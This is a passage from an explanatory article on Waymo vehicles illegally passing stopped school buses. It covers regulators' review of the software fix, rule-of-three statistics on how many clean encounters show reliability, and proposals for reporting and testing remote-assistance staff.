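By then there were signs that the update was not enough. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 illegal passings that the Austin school district had documented. The Robot Report, citing the district's letter, reported that five happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would fix the problem. In early December Waymo still believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*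 (2025).

The Austin district had counted 20 incidents by early January 2026, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Later incidents on 12 January, 14 January and 25 March bring the city's total to at least 23. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Atlanta schools recorded six more, for a total of at least 29 in the two cities.

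In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of Waymo's software fix because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the update. Its total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the agency's filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

That shows the problem continued, but the update may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while NHTSA had much longer to collect later incidents. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the eight school months after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly average would have fallen from ten to about four. The later incidents may also have had other causes. The one on 12 January followed a remote agent's wrong answer, which the November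 update was not designed to prevent.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a ticket.

The biggest gap is the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. Twenty-three failures in Austin would be 1 in 100 if the cars met 2,300 stopped buses there, but 1 in 10,000 if they met 230,000. Waymo probably has at least an estimate, because it mentions "increased rates" of passing stopped buses in its recall report, as well as a review of how often human drivers do the same. It should publish the number of encounters and failures for each software release.

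### How many clean encounters are enough?

Suppose a fleet meets N stopped school buses and handles every one correctly. It may be very reliable, or it may have been lucky. If the true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of a clean run is:

(1 − p)^N

By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives a limit of roughly p = 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is called the rule of three. The last column below assumes a fleet that meets 200 stopped buses every school day.

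| Clean encounters | Upper limit on the failure rate | School days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150 |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take most of a school year without a failure. With one failure, it would take about 47,000 encounters.

The same rule also applies to crash statistics. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles, but the rule gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. In Los Angeles, where Waymo had none in 67.1 million miles, the upper limit is 0.045, well below the benchmark of 0.15.

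The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but software updates can change it. Clean encounters before August 2025, however many, could not have predicted what Waymo's cars did in September. Restarting the count with each release would address this, but a release may not be in use for long enough. Waymo began replacing the faulty release after 11 weeks. At 200 buses a day, even a perfect record over that time would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 3,700.

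A company could still rely on evidence gathered before an update if it could show that the update didn't change how its cars behave around school buses. That is hard to show, since the August fault came from a change to the prediction software. A better approach is to replay every recorded bus encounter in simulation before each release. This could catch some new faults within hours, provided the simulated bus and traffic respond realistically to the car.

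Similar scenes are another problem. If 100 cars pass the same stop on the same sunny morning, they may all succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose 30,000 encounters came from 300 bus stops, and the result at each stop was always the same. They would amount to only 300 independent encounters, and the limit would be 1 in 100. A useful test record needs different buses, streets, weather and lighting.

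The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If half go unnoticed, the limit doubles to 6/N. The bus in the 12 January incident had cameras that film passing cars, according to the NTSB. A district without such cameras could report no failures even if some had occurred.

### What the companies won't disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often remote staff help their vehicles, and his office's report doesn't give their reasons. They may consider the figure a trade secret. A raw count would also be easy to misread, because it would include questions that the cars later resolved themselves.

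Markey's office argues that lawmakers, regulators and the public need the figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles are and what risks they pose. It considers Tesla's refusal especially worrying because Tesla's staff can also drive the cars. The companies could make the figure harder to misread by reporting answered requests separately from withdrawn ones, and questions about litter separately from questions about school buses.

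Teoh and colleagues found that the federal crash database doesn't distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. Its entries for driverless Waymo crashes list no operator, even though Waymo uses remote assistance, while its entries for driverless Cruise crashes list a remote operator. The researchers want NHTSA to record who or what was driving immediately before each impact, and to require companies to report mileage by month and location.

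The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator's planned bill would include "robust reporting requirements". Counting requests for help wouldn't be enough, because a fleet could make few requests and still get bad answers. Companies should also report how often the answers were wrong, which they can find out by testing their staff.

### Testing the people

A company can measure its agents' accuracy by planting requests with known answers among the real ones. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff check.

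For school buses, the test could work like this:

1. The company collects recordings of buses whose signals were definitely on or definitely off, using the bus's own cameras to confirm.
2. It sends these recordings to agents through the normal queue, without marking them as tests. No vehicle acts on the answers.
3. It counts the two kinds of mistake separately. Answering "No" when the signals are on could endanger a child, while answering "Yes" when they are off only causes a delay.
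4. It varies the conditions at random, for example by blurring the video, adding delay or showing other drivers passing the bus, and compares the results.

The last step could help show whether the drivers who passed the bus on 12 January influenced the agent. If agents answer "No" more often after watching other cars go past, the company can warn them about this effect or crop those cars out of the picture.

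These tests would produce evidence much faster than waiting for real buses. With 70 agents on duty in each of three daily shifts, one planted request per agent per shift would give 210 a day. If agents wrongly answered "No" to six of 300 requests that showed active signals, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. Judging individual agents would take far longer, so the results are better suited to assessing the system than to disciplining staff.

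Planted requests take up agents' time, which could delay a real vehicle at busy times. But a company that plants them only at quiet times won't learn how agents perform under pressure. It could instead simulate a busy queue in a separate training session, although agents who know it is an exercise will probably be more careful.

The company also needs to test how the car responds to a wrong answer. On a closed track, engineers could park a school bus with its lights flashing, wait for the car to ask about it, and reply "No". They could repeat this in rain, in low sun and with a van hiding one of the lights. This would be a cheap way to check the companies' claim that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice.
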